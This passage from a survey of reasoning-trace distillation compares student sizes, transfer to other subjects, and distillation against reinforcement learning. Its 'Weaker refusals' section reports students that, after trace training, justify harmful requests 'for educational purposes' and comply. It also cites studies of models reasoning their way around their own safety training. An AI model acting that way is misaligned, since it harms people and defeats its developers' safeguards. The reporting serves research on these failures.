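| 14B | 54.3 | 59.2 | 49.9 | 52.9 |
| 32B | 59.3 | 73.0 | 53.0 | 59.5 |

Long traces beat short solutions only for students with at least 7 billion parameters. The four Llama students followed the same pattern, with long traces becoming the better choice somewhere between 3 and 8 billion parameters. Li, Yue and colleagues call the small students' disadvantage the learnability gap. The teacher's size mattered less, as the 1.5-billion-parameter student scored only 0.8 points higher with the small teacher, little more than one AIME problem adds to the average.

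The gap is between two ways of training a student, so a student that did worse with long traces may still have improved on its base model. The large advantage of long traces for the 32-billion-parameter student also calls for some caution, because students of that size were trained with LoRA and at ten times the learning rate of the smaller ones.

Li, Yue and colleagues suspect that small students lack the necessary knowledge. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised in mathematics had a smaller gap than the general model of the same size. They also found that the tokens whose rankings changed most in the students after training on long traces were mainly stylistic ones, such as "wait", "But" and "Let".

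To remedy this, the researchers mixed one long trace with every four short solutions. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen student scored 45.9% on the mixture, compared with 43.4% on short solutions alone and 40.3% on long traces alone. The equivalent Llama student scored 35.1% on the mixture, compared with 33.1% on short solutions and 32.5% on long traces. The gains over short solutions are small, and luck may account for some of the Qwen student's gain because the one-in-five share was the best of several the researchers tried on it.

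But 7,500 traces is a small set. In *Through the Valley*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) trained nine students on sets of 8,000 to 220,000 correct R1 traces, starting afresh for each set. They averaged the scores on AIME 2024, MATH-500 and another American contest, AMC 2023.

With 8,000 traces, students of every size got worse. Qwen2.5-14B fell from 50% to 45%, and Google's Gemma-3-1B fell from 24% to about 6%. More traces reversed the damage, and larger students needed fewer of them. The 14-billion-parameter student was well above its starting score with 16,000 traces, while the 1.5-billion-parameter one needed 32,000 to score slightly above where it started. The two weakest students did not recover even with 220,000 traces. Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 11%, down from 14%, and Gemma-3-1B scored 15%, down from 24%.

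The students began writing responses that looked reflective long before they solved more problems. Luo and colleagues counted a response as reflective only if it contained a phrase such as "double-check" and a second model classified it as re-examining its own work. Among the Qwen students, training on 8,000 traces raised the share of such responses on MATH-500 from under 5% to about 75%, while accuracy fell. In the 1.5- and 3-billion-parameter students, reflective responses were about 2,000 tokens longer than non-reflective ones.

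To see whether length itself caused the harm, the researchers gave the students 400 arithmetic expressions with 5 to 15 operations, which require no strategy or special knowledge. After training on 8,000 traces, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen student wrote about 3,600 tokens per expression instead of 600, and its accuracy fell by 30%. Students in this condition often restated an equation several times and still got it wrong. This fits the theory that errors accumulate. But the experiment didn't vary length independently of training, so the training may have directly weakened the students' ability to do arithmetic.

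Every run updated the student's parameters 3,000 to 4,000 times, but each update averaged over 8 traces with the smallest training set and 128 with the largest. Some of the harm seen with the smallest training sets may therefore have come from erratic updates rather than a shortage of traces.

### Responses that never reach an answer

Small students can copy the habit of checking to the point that they never stop checking. Yin, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Marco-o1 v2*, call this "formalistic long-time thinking." In one of their examples, five men and nine women stand in a circle, and the student has to find the probability that every man is opposite a woman. It correctly counts 13! circular arrangements, starts to reconsider how to treat rotations, and then repeats "positions are considered up to" without ever giving an answer.

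In another example, a student has to translate a polite Chinese greeting into English. It writes an acceptable translation, questions it, writes another and questions that too. It could produce a good answer but couldn't check its answers well enough to settle on one.

Yin and colleagues also trained four students of 1 to 8 billion parameters on Sky-T1, a set of QwQ traces that had worked well for a 32-billion-parameter model. All four got worse at mathematics. On MATH-500, Llama-3.2-1B fell from 33.0% to 19.0% and Llama-3.1-8B from 47.0% to 44.0%. Scores fell far more on a test of following instructions over several turns of conversation, where Llama-3.1-8B went from 76.2% to 31.6% in English.

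The team's own training set avoided most of this damage. To build it, one general model proposed steps, a different model checked them for mistakes, and a search procedure explored the resulting tree of partial solutions. Training on the successful paths raised Llama-3.2-1B's MATH-500 score to 38.6% and slightly raised the larger Llama student's instruction-following score, to 76.6%. Small students can therefore benefit from traces that include reflection, but the two training sets differ in too many ways to tell which difference explains the results.

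The paper's highest rates of unanswered questions came after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one response over another. After supervised training on the team's own traces, Llama-3.1-8B gave no usable answer to 5% of the MATH-500 problems and 2% of a set of block-stacking puzzles. When the researchers then applied direct preference optimisation, the rates rose to 32% and 94%.

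### Whether a student can finish the teacher's solution

Researchers can tell from a student's scores after training that it failed to benefit from its traces, but not which traces were the problem. In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) propose a test called prefix recovery that can be run before distillation. They take a teacher's solution that reached the correct answer, show the student the first 25%, 50% or 75% of it, and have the student write the rest four times for each length. The trace's recovery score is the share of the twelve attempts that end in the correct answer.

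For instance, a student that saw R1's trace about the sum of square roots up to the formula √(*n*⁴ + 289) would only have to find the *n* that makes it a whole number. If it could finish from there but not from an earlier point, it would lack the derivation of the formula. If it failed from every point, the whole approach would probably be too hard for it.

Li, Guo and colleagues tested three Qwen3 models on the same 1,000 traces. Half were "fragile", meaning the smallest model had a low success rate on them, and half were "robust".

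| Student | All traces (%) | Fragile (%) | Robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 71.0 | 48.0 | 94.0 |
| 1.7B | 85.5 | 72.5 | 98.4 |
| 4B | 91.9 | 84.8 | 99.1 |

The smallest model failed to finish partly written correct solutions 29% of the time, compared with 8% for the 4-billion-parameter model. Almost all of the improvement came from fragile traces. Those traces also became much easier for the smallest model when it saw more of each one. Its recovery rate was 66 percentage points lower on fragile traces than on robust ones after seeing a quarter of the solution, and 23 points lower after seeing three-quarters.

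The averages depend on the half-and-half selection, so they don't estimate how a student would do on a typical training set. Prefix recovery also overlaps with ordinary problem-solving ability. The student's initial success rate and the length of the trace together explained 60% of the variation in recovery. A student that can finish a solution may also have nothing to learn from it. The robust traces had nearly perfect prefix recovery because even the smallest model could already handle them.

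The test does identify students for which the choice of training method matters. Training with reverse KL, which uses the teacher's full probabilities, raised the 0.6-billion-parameter student's score on a set of olympiad problems by 4.3 points but left the 4-billion-parameter student's score unchanged. The training text was limited to 1,024 tokens, so it is unknown whether the pattern holds for traces ten times as long.

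### Polished solutions and familiar ones

A solution can also be hard to learn from because of how it is written. *The Quality-Utility Paradox* had its student, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, attempt 100,000 problems eight times each, and kept one correct solution for each of the roughly 34,000 it solved. The paper then prepared three alternatives for the same problems: the student's solutions edited by OpenAI's GPT-5.2, new solutions by GPT-5.2, and the solutions that came with the problems in NuminaMath.

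A reward model, which scores how good a solution looks, rated all three alternatives higher than the student's own work. The last two columns show the student's average score on five mathematics benchmarks after training with two different losses.

| Training solutions | Reward score | Standard loss (%) | Reweighted loss (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's own | 1.47 | 22.7 | 37.1 |
| Student's own, edited by GPT-5.2 | 1.70 | 19.6 | 34.1 |
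| NuminaMath's | 1.78 | 16.7 | 31.3 |
| GPT-5.2's | 1.88 | 23.3 | 30.0 |

With the reweighted loss, which multiplies each token's usual loss by the probability the student gave that token, the solutions that looked worst were the most useful. In the earlier example of three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.01, this reweighting cuts the third token's share of the loss from 85% to 9%. Training therefore almost ignores tokens the student found unlikely, which favours text in the student's own style. With the standard loss, however, GPT-5.2's solutions did slightly better than the student's.

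GPT-5.2's edits lowered the score by about 3 points under both losses, which is better evidence that polishing can hurt. The edits made the text denser by removing spaces around symbols and some of the words that linked equations. When a different model corrected the logic in the student's solutions but kept their style, the student did at least as well as when it trained on its own solutions. But that model came from the same Qwen family as the student, so the choice of editor may have helped as much as the instruction to preserve style.

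The design also gave the stronger model little chance to help, because the student could already solve every problem in the set. The scores may be noisy too. The researchers describe them as averages over 16 attempts, but every AIME score corresponds to a whole number of problems out of thirty, as it would after a single attempt.

### From mathematics to other subjects

A student that had learned to reason, and not just to do competition mathematics, should also improve on subjects missing from its training. In 2025, the prevailing view was that supervised fine-tuning does not produce this broader improvement. The title of *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025), which tested models on synthetic tasks, became the slogan for that view. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported a similar pattern in models fine-tuned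 on mathematics, whose gains transferred little to other areas.

*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that such results depend on experimental conditions. Chu's team trained without long traces, and Huan's trained for relatively few passes over the data. Ren's team had Qwen3-32B write long traces for 20,480 mathematics problems, kept one correct trace for each problem, and trained several students on these traces for eight passes. The students were pretrained models that had not yet been tuned to follow instructions.

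After one pass through the training data, Ren and colleagues found the same pattern as Huan's team. Qwen3-14B's score on AIME 2024 rose from 14.7% to 44.3%, but its score on GPQA-Diamond rose by only 3 points, and its score on IFEval, which uses a program to check whether a model followed instructions, fell by 10.

The results changed when the student trained for eight passes. The next table shows averages over three training runs. The last column gives the mean length, in tokens, of the student's responses to GPQA-Diamond questions.

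| Passes over the data | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond | IFEval | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.7 | 37.5 | 41.8 | 64.2 | 1,000 |
| ¼ | 24.3 | 15.5 | 29.3 | 35.6 | 23,300 |
| 1 | 48.3 | 42.0 | 46.1 | 58.2 | 17,000 |
| 4 | 61.3 | 53.3 | 60.0 | 65.9 | 10,000 |
| 8 | 66.0 | 54.5 | 63.4 | 68.4 | 9,000 |

Early in training, the student got much worse at programming, science and following instructions, while its AIME score rose. It then recovered and eventually passed its starting scores on all three. The early fall was probably largely because many responses did not finish within the limit of 32,768 tokens. Responses to science questions averaged 23,300 tokens, so many must have come close to the limit or reached it.

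The same fall and recovery appeared with traces written by R1, with traces about programming, and in IBM's Granite-4.1-8B, whose score on AIME 2024 fell from 36.3% to 1.0% before rising to 54.7%. Training can also go on too long. Qwen3-14B's scores fell again, including on mathematics, with 16 passes over the training data and a high, constant learning rate.

Repetition itself seems to help. In another comparison, one student saw 2,500 traces eight times each and another saw 20,000 traces once, with the same number of updates. The first scored 61.7% on AIME 2024 and 59.9% on GPQA-Diamond, and the second scored 48.0% and 46.8%. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same conclusion. More variety still helped when repetition was equal, as eight passes over all 20,000 traces gave 66.0% and 63.3%. These results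 may partly explain why s1 gained so much from five passes over 1,000 traces.

Ren and colleagues then changed the training text. One set removed each trace but kept the short written solution that followed it. Another paired the same problems with NuminaMath's human-written solutions, which often lacked steps. The third contained 20,000 traces for the arithmetic game Countdown. All scores are for Qwen3-14B after eight passes. MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice test across many subjects.

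| Training text | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | MMLU-Pro | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7 | 37.5 | 61.8 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics traces | 66.0 | 55.1 | 74.4 | 68.9 |
| The same without traces | 17.0 | 40.3 | 69.1 | 71.7 |
| NuminaMath solutions | 14.0 | 20.4 | 59.0 | 52.8 |
| Countdown traces | 41.7 | 43.8 | 65.4 | 61.3 |

Nearly all of the gain on AIME and most of the gain on LiveCodeBench came from the traces. Adding traces to the same solutions also raised the GPQA-Diamond score by 15 points. But training on the solutions alone produced more than half of the improvement on MMLU-Pro, and it improved IFEval more than training with traces did. The student started as a raw pretrained model, so part of its apparent transfer to other subjects must come from learning to answer questions in an orderly way.

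The game Countdown uses only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, yet training on it raised the AIME score by 27 points, while training on clean solutions to real competition problems raised it by 2. In Countdown traces, a solver tries combinations, abandons them and checks totals. Ren and colleagues conclude that such procedures can transfer to problems with different subject matter.

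The student also wrote more than twice as much on AIME after Countdown training, so some of the gain may come from working for longer. The traces taught it no competition mathematics, so it must already have known the mathematics it needed. By contrast, Countdown traces raised the AIME score of InternLM2.5-20B, a larger but weaker student, only from 1.7% to 2.3%, while mathematics traces raised it to 16.7%.

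These experiments revise the earlier findings more than they refute them. Ren and colleagues reproduced the weak transfer after one pass through the training data and showed that it was temporary for a capable student. They did not repeat the synthetic tasks that Chu's team used. They also chose untuned models to study how models gain new abilities, not how they lose old ones. The students in *Marco-o1 v2* were already instruction-tuned, and they lost much of their ability to follow instructions.

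### The same traces with four sizes of student

Ren and colleagues trained each of four Qwen3 students on the mathematics traces for eight passes. The cells show percentage scores before and after training, and the last column gives the mean length of the trained students' responses to AIME problems.

| Student | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond | MMLU-Pro | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
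| 1.7B | 5.7 → 5.0 | 9.1 → 7.0 | 14.3 → 9.4 | 22.0 → 33.7 | 29,900 |
| 4B | 11.0 → 30.7 | 20.6 → 24.4 | 14.6 → 37.9 | 35.5 → 64.8 | 23,200 |
| 8B | 12.0 → 47.7 | 29.1 → 31.0 | 37.5 → 48.5 | 55.2 → 69.5 | 19,200 |
| 14B | 14.7 → 66.0 | 37.5 → 55.1 | 41.8 → 63.3 | 61.8 → 74.4 | 16,900 |

The smallest student got slightly worse on three of these tests and on MATH-500, where its score fell from 58.9% to 56.2%. Its MMLU-Pro score rose by nearly 12 points, although the paper describes the student's gains as marginal or negative on every benchmark. The traces probably contributed little to that rise, because the same student reached 35.6% after training on the solutions alone.

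The student scored 9.4% on GPQA-Diamond, where random guessing earns 25%, so it must often have failed to give a valid answer. Its responses averaged 28,200 tokens, close to the limit. When trained on the solutions without traces, it averaged 1,800 tokens and scored 27.1%, about what guessing would earn. The long traces had lowered its score by teaching it to keep writing until it reached the limit, not by removing any science it knew.

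In one of the paper's examples, a number theory problem, the 1.7-billion-parameter student finds the right candidates early but then writes dozens of times that it will check 17, 53 and 71, without making progress. The 14-billion-parameter student checks each candidate, confirms the result by a second method and gives the correct answer, 3.

Ren and colleagues also compared how well the two students predicted the teacher's text, using 11 long traces from the training set. The larger student gave 89% of the tokens a higher probability than the smaller one did. "Therefore", "alternatively", "maybe" and "wait" were prominent among the words where its advantage was largest. The smaller student had learned much of the local calculation but was worse at predicting when the teacher would change direction. Learning theory predicts this pattern for a student that can write "wait" but can't tell when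 it is needed. However, the words were ranked by raw counts, which favors common words, and predicting the teacher's "wait" is easier than finding one's own mistake.

### Weaker refusals

The traces that improved the larger students' reasoning also made them more likely to comply with harmful requests. Ren and colleagues gave the students 300 such requests, and GPT-4.1 judged whether each final answer fully complied. Qwen3-14B complied with 20.0% before training, 23.3% after training on the solutions without traces, and 53.7% after training on the traces. Compliance also rose substantially in Qwen3-8B and InternLM2.5-20B.

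The problems and solutions were the same in both sets, so training on mathematics alone cannot explain the difference. The untrained models often refused in a sentence or two. After training on traces, a model typically noted the danger, found a justification such as "for educational purposes", and then provided the harmful details with warnings. A keyword search found this kind of self-justification in 67.3% of the student's responses after training on traces, 31.0% after training without them, and 6.3% before training. Longer reasoning gives such a search more text to match, so these figures may exaggerate the difference.

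Ren and colleagues hypothesize that the student learned to keep trying new approaches whenever one failed, and then treated its own reluctance as one more obstacle. If they are right, the harm is a form of transfer, because a habit learned from mathematics carried over to a situation where it is unwelcome.

The students had no separate safety training, so the percentages are limited evidence about finished products. But safety-trained models can have the problem too. Yong and Bach's *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) describes models that, after harmless fine-tuning, use their reasoning to get around their safety training.

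### What sets the threshold

The number of parameters can't fully explain the students' scores. After training on the same mathematics traces, the 20-billion-parameter InternLM student scored 16.7% on AIME 2024, while the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 student scored 30.7%. DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student reached 28.9% on the same contest, while Ren's slightly larger one stayed at 5.0%. DeepSeek's student started from a model specialised in mathematics and trained on nearly 40 times as many examples.

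Knowledge from pretraining explains some of this. The clearest evidence is Li, Yue and colleagues' comparison of two 1.5-billion-parameter models, in which the mathematics specialist had less trouble with long traces. The Countdown experiment is further evidence, since training on the game, which contains no advanced mathematics, helped only the students that already knew some advanced mathematics.

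A student's starting score does not reliably predict how much it will gain. Google's Gemma3-27B rose from 26.3% to 89.1% on MATH-500, while Qwen3-1.7B started at 58.9% and gained nothing. Gemma's first score may have greatly understated its mathematical knowledge, because a raw pretrained model often fails to present an answer properly. Or its size may have helped it keep track of a long argument, which the 1.7-billion-parameter student could not do. Larger models also retain more from pretraining, so comparing models of different sizes within one family, such as Qwen3, can't separate the two explanations.

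The fit between student and teacher seems to matter less than the student's size. Replacing Qwen3-32B's traces with R1's lowered the 8-billion-parameter student's AIME score from 47.7% to 40.0% but raised its GPQA-Diamond score from 48.5% to 55.0% and its LiveCodeBench score from 31.0% to 42.1%. GPT-5.2's edits lowered a small student's score by about 3 points. Effects of this size could change the outcome for a borderline student, but they are much smaller than the differences between the 1.7-billion-parameter student and the 14-billion-parameter one.

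The studies also used different baselines. Li, Yue and colleagues asked whether training on long traces beat training on short solutions, while Luo and colleagues and Ren and colleagues asked whether it beat no training. Long traces can improve a student without beating short solutions. Li's team also had each student always choose its most probable token. Luo's team avoided this setting because it makes models that write at length repeat themselves. Such repetition would have penalised students of long traces in particular.

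The amount of training may be the most important difference. Li's students made two passes over 7,500 examples, so they saw fewer examples in total than Ren's students saw in each of their eight passes. Li's smaller students also trained at a fifth of Ren's learning rate. At that lower rate, even Qwen3-14B was worse at programming and following instructions after one pass than before training. If larger students recover from this early decline sooner, a short experiment will show a gap between large and small students even where the small ones would have recovered with more training.

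Longer training isn't enough for every student. Qwen2.5-0.5B was still below its starting score after 220,000 traces, and Qwen3-1.7B's scores levelled off well before its eighth pass. But Luo and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-0.5B had learned something its score didn't reflect. They applied reinforcement learning to the version trained on 128,000 traces, which scored below the original model. Its responses quickly became shorter and it finished 13% above the baseline, so at least part of its problem was that it had not learned when to stop.

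## Comparisons with answer-only training, reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation

Luo and colleagues' smallest student did better than its base model only after reinforcement learning was added to its training on traces. A developer could also use reinforcement learning from the start, train the student on answers alone, or have a teacher grade the student's own attempts. Training on traces is worthwhile only if the same student learns more from them than from these alternatives. Fair comparisons are hard because the methods need different amounts of data and computing, and a student trained on long traces writes much more before it answers.

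### Answers without traces

In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B on questions and answers alone, and then on the written solutions of three commercial models. The vendors hide the models' full reasoning, so the training text contained only the summaries that users see. The scores below are percentages, averaged over three training runs.

| Training text | GSM8K | MATH |
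|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Answers only | 3.4 | 11.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.8 | 12.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.6 | 16.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.8 | 14.8 |

Training the student on written solutions instead of answers alone raised its score by about 50 points on GSM8K and by 1 to 5 points on MATH.

Output format may explain some of the 50-point gap, but not much of it. The base model's 0.8% suggests that it often failed to state its answer in a form the grader recognises. But the answer-only student was trained on thousands of correctly presented answers and still scored 3.4%.

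The other possibility is that the student needs to write out steps before answering, which an answer-only student can't do because it has to produce the result immediately. A 3-billion-parameter model may be able to do each calculation in a grade-school problem but not all of them at once, and almost any worked solutions would teach it to go one step at a time. If so, most of the gap comes from arithmetic the base model could already do.

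Another result in the same paper supports this explanation. When Allouah and colleagues trained the same student on traces from the 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, it scored about 57% on GSM8K and 15% on MATH. Traces from a small open model therefore helped about as much as traces from the commercial models, which would be surprising if the quality of the reasoning were the main limit. Testing the base model with a few worked examples in its prompt would show more directly how much it could already do.

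Traces can help with hard mathematics, despite the small margin on MATH. Ren's 14-billion-parameter student scored 49 points higher on AIME 2024 after training on solutions with traces than on the same solutions without them, and the web agent's task completion rate in the 2026 study fell by 8 points when its traces were removed. A 3-billion-parameter student may make too many mistakes in long solutions to benefit much from attempting them.

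Answer-only training takes the least compute, but Griot and colleagues found it unstable when they adjusted all of the student's parameters. Their rewritten traces were a compromise between answers and full traces. Training on them was 2 to 7.6 times faster than training on the originals, and the students' own reasoning became 3 to 19 times shorter, but accuracy fell by a few points.

### Exact traces and visible summaries

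Since students can learn from summaries, a developer that hides its model's full reasoning may still reveal much of what a student needs. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, describes an internal study of how much the exact traces add. The company trained two copies of the same pretrained student on a teacher's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity. One copy learned from the final responses, reasoning summaries and tool interactions that users normally see, and the other learned from the exact traces.

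After supervised fine-tuning, the student trained on the exact traces usually did better than the other student on cybersecurity benchmarks. OpenAI then trained both further with reinforcement learning. According to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026), the student trained on the exact traces stayed ahead only with the largest amount of computing tested, and the other student did better with less. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* specifies that this computing was for inference, meaning the computing a model uses to answer.

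A student that has copied long traces may need a large budget to finish its work, as many of the small students described earlier did. The other student may also have learned some of the same procedures on its own during reinforcement learning. OpenAI concludes that protecting its models' reasoning can limit the transfer of cyberattack skills. The result after reinforcement learning supports that conclusion only for users who can run the largest budget. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in keeping the reasoning private.

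The Decoder's *AI study reveals key factors behind LLM's long-term reasoning abilities* describes an earlier study of Llama-3.1-8B and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model. Fine-tuning on long traces gave better results than fine-tuning on short ones, and it made later reinforcement learning more effective. The two studies don't directly conflict, because a short trace is not a summary of a long one and these models were learning mathematics.

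### The same compute spent on a larger student

Traces are long, so training on them takes more compute. In *Scale or Reason?*, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) asked whether that extra compute would be better used to train a larger student without traces. They had the teacher, Qwen3-235B, answer every prompt twice, once with its reasoning mode on and once with it off. They then trained Qwen2.5 students of five sizes on each set of responses for one pass. The students without traces learned from the teacher's ordinary responses, which can include explanation, so this was not answer-only training.

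The table shows average percentage scores after training on 1.3 million general-purpose prompts. The open-ended mathematics benchmarks were GSM8K, MATH-500 and AIME.

| Student | Open-ended mathematics, no traces | Open-ended mathematics, traces | General multiple-choice, no traces | General multiple-choice, traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 17.7 | 22.4 | 49.6 | 43.5 |
| 1.5B | 24.1 | 43.7 | 65.2 | 65.0 |
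| 3B | 39.9 | 55.4 | 72.0 | 75.6 |
| 7B | 45.0 | 66.3 | 79.1 | 84.2 |
| 14B | 53.6 | 74.7 | 82.3 | 90.4 |

For students of the same size, traces clearly helped in mathematics. The 3-billion-parameter student with traces even beat the 14-billion-parameter student without them.

For the same amount of compute, a larger student trained without traces often did better than a smaller one trained with them. On open-ended mathematics, the 7-billion-parameter student without traces scored about as well as the 1.5-billion-parameter student with them, using 1.6 times less training compute. On general multiple-choice questions, the 7-billion-parameter student without traces slightly beat the 3-billion-parameter student with them, using a fifth of the training compute.

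The paper contradicts itself about larger students. It first reports that no student trained on traces matched a student trained without them using the same compute, but later reports that from 7 billion parameters upward, traces gave the best accuracy for the training compute on open-ended tasks. The students that Boizard and colleagues trained can't show which is right. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by tokens, so the two compute comparisons above imply that training a student of a given size on traces takes at least seven times as much compute. A 7-billion-parameter student trained on traces should therefore be compared with a student trained without them that has about 50 billion parameters or more, but the largest in the study had 14 billion.

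Students trained on traces also take more compute to run, because they wrote 7 to 15 times as much as students of the same size trained without traces. Much of that writing was wasted. Responses with wrong answers were 1.5 to 2 times as long as those with right answers, and the smaller students often restated the problem or tried approaches that failed. Cutting off long responses saved compute but reduced accuracy too much to be worthwhile.

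Students that trained first on ordinary responses and then on traces got most of the benefit of traces when these made up only a quarter of the examples. Students trained on a shuffled mix of the two, with 25% to 50% traces, improved substantially at mathematics and still wrote short responses. Longer responses therefore can't explain their gain, which makes this some of the better evidence that traces teach more than a habit of writing more. *NaturalThoughts* (2025) also mixed full traces with examples that gave only the final answer, and found that the mixture made its student more efficient.

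### Reinforcement learning from the same base model

Reinforcement learning needs no teacher. In GRPO, a widely used version, the model attempts each problem several times and a program marks each attempt as right (1) or wrong (0). Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?*, give the formula for how strongly an attempt counts:

$$\hat{A}_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\operatorname{std}(r)}$$

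where *r*ᵢ is the attempt's mark, *r̄* is the average mark for that problem, and std(*r*) is the standard deviation of the marks. If two of eight attempts are right, each right one counts +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes every token of the right attempts more likely and every token of the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are wrong, the marks don't differ and the model learns nothing from that problem. Reinforcement learning therefore depends on the model already succeeding now and then, whereas a teacher's trace can show a solution that the student would never have found.

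DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning alone and judged that fine-tuning a model of that size on R1's traces worked better. Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*, tested the same idea with much less data. They had R1 attempt all 920 AIME problems from 1983 to 2023 once each, kept every trace, including the roughly 15% with wrong answers, and trained Qwen2.5-32B on them for five passes. They compared the resulting model with three that other teams had trained from the same base model with reinforcement learning.

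The table gives percentage scores for two contests held in February 2025, after the base model's release. HMMT is the Harvard–MIT tournament. The last column gives the average response length, in tokens, on AIME 2025 problems.

| Model | Training problems | AIME 2025 | AIME 2025, pass@8 | HMMT | HMMT, pass@8 | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | none | 8.3 | 27.9 | 1.9 | 10.0 | 1,088 |
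| SimpleRL | 8,000 | 10.2 | 28.1 | 5.4 | 9.3 | 1,298 |
| DAPO | 17,000 | 32.9 | 51.7 | 13.8 | 28.3 | 6,610 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | 57,000 | 33.3 | 53.4 | 20.9 | 38.3 | 9,522 |
| Student of R1 | 920 | 50.0 | 74.7 | 34.6 | 65.0 | 15,034 |

The student scored well above Open-Reasoner-Zero on both contests. Its lead was much smaller on GPQA-Diamond (60.0% against 57.7%) and MATH-500 (93.8% against 90.7%).

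Only the starting model was the same in this comparison. The student used far fewer problems and much less computing, since reinforcement learning often generates more than 16 responses per problem over thousands of training steps. But the student's traces came from a much larger model that DeepSeek had already trained by reinforcement learning, and the comparison doesn't count that training. The student also wrote about one and a half times as much as Open-Reasoner-Zero on AIME 2025, and more than twice as much as DAPO. The result shows that distillation is the better choice for a developer who already has access to R1, but it doesn't show that training on traces teaches a model more than reinforcement learning does for the same total effort.

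Hu and colleagues also compared the models' vocabulary. The models trained by reinforcement learning wrote much like their base model: they used formal steps and almost never wrote "wait" or "alternatively". The student wrote like R1. When the researchers blocked the student from producing such words, its score fell but remained comparable, and it expressed doubt or changed its approach in other ways.

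### What pass@k can show about new abilities

One interpretation of these results is that distillation gives a model new abilities, while reinforcement learning only makes it more reliable at what it can already do. The claim about reinforcement learning comes largely from a 2025 study led by Yang Yue of Tsinghua University. The Decoder's *So-called reasoning models are more efficient but not more capable* reports that models trained by reinforcement learning in this study solved more problems than their base models when each had only a few attempts. With many attempts, the base models overtook them in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning.

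Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving any problem on each attempt, and reinforcement learning turns it into a model that always solves 70% of the problems and never solves the rest. Its pass@1 rises from 5% to 70%. But with 64 attempts per problem, the base model solves 96% of the problems at least once, while the trained model still solves 70%. Training has made the model much more useful but reduced the range of problems it can solve.

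Yue concluded that this kind of training "doesn't enable the model to solve problems that the base model can't solve." The study's manual review of the base models' reasoning supported this, finding strategies that researchers had credited to reinforcement learning.

*NaturalThoughts* cites Yue's study in arguing for training on a teacher's traces first, because they can add new elements of reasoning for reinforcement learning to build on. The pass@8 scores in Hu's comparison seem to support this. R1's student solved 74.7% of the AIME 2025 problems at least once in eight attempts, compared with 27.9% for its base model. SimpleRL nearly tripled the base model's average on HMMT without raising its pass@8, which fits Yue's account of reinforcement learning.

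But eight attempts are too few to distinguish new abilities from greater reliability. A base model with a 2% chance of solving a problem has a pass@8 of 15%. If training raises the chance to 20%, pass@8 rises to 83%, even though the base model could already solve the problem and would have a 99% chance of doing so at least once in 256 attempts. DAPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero also nearly doubled their base model's pass@8 on AIME 2025, so by this measure reinforcement learning would count as adding abilities too.

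Using many more attempts creates the opposite problem, because lucky guesses count as successes. An AIME problem has 1,000 possible answers, so a program that guessed at random would be right at least once in 256 attempts about 23% of the time. A language model can rule out many of those answers without solving the problem, so its guesses would succeed more often. A base model's high pass@k may partly reflect such guesses, unless someone reads the solutions.

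A model may also be able to solve a problem that it never solves in testing. *Transfer-Stratified On-Policy Distillation for RL-Improved Reasoning Teachers* (Chen, Shao and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about its own tests, which used eight attempts. A model with a 1% chance of success on each attempt would fail all eight 92% of the time. For the same reason, when a trained model scores lower than its base model at a high *k*, training may have made some solutions very rare without removing them entirely.

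The AI researcher Nathan Lambert also objected to Yue's conclusion, according to The Decoder, because the study's models had trained only on MATH and GSM8K, which he considered too narrow to reveal the limits of reinforcement learning. Yue acknowledged that the study covered only models that had gone straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, without fine-tuning on traces first.

Wei and Kim's graph model suggests that reliability and ability cannot always be separated. Their untrained model would always reach the target eventually, but on a long branch it would need more steps than anyone could run. Pass@k with unlimited attempts would score it the same as the model trained by reinforcement learning, although only the trained model could solve the problem in practice.

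These comparisons best support the conclusion that training a strong base model on a few hundred of R1's traces raised its success within eight attempts more than three reinforcement-learning runs from early 2025 did. They don't show whether the base model could have solved the same problems with hundreds of attempts.

### How on-policy distillation works

On-policy distillation combines parts of both methods. As in reinforcement learning, the student writes its own attempts, and as in ordinary distillation, a stronger model provides the guidance. Each round of training has three steps:

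1. The student reads a problem and writes a complete response.
2. The teacher reads the student's response and, at every position, calculates the probabilities it would have given to the possible next tokens. It doesn't write a solution of its own.
3. Training adjusts the student's parameters so that its probabilities at those positions move closer to the teacher's.

The next round uses the updated student, so the training text changes as the student does. If the student outputs that 17² is 279, an error that a stored trace would almost never contain, the teacher's feedback covers that error and whatever the student generates after it.

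The usual measure of distance is reverse KL. Chen and colleagues describe a simple way to estimate it from the token *y*ₜ that the student actually wrote:

$$r_t=\log\frac{\pi_S(y_t)}{\pi_T(y_t)}$$

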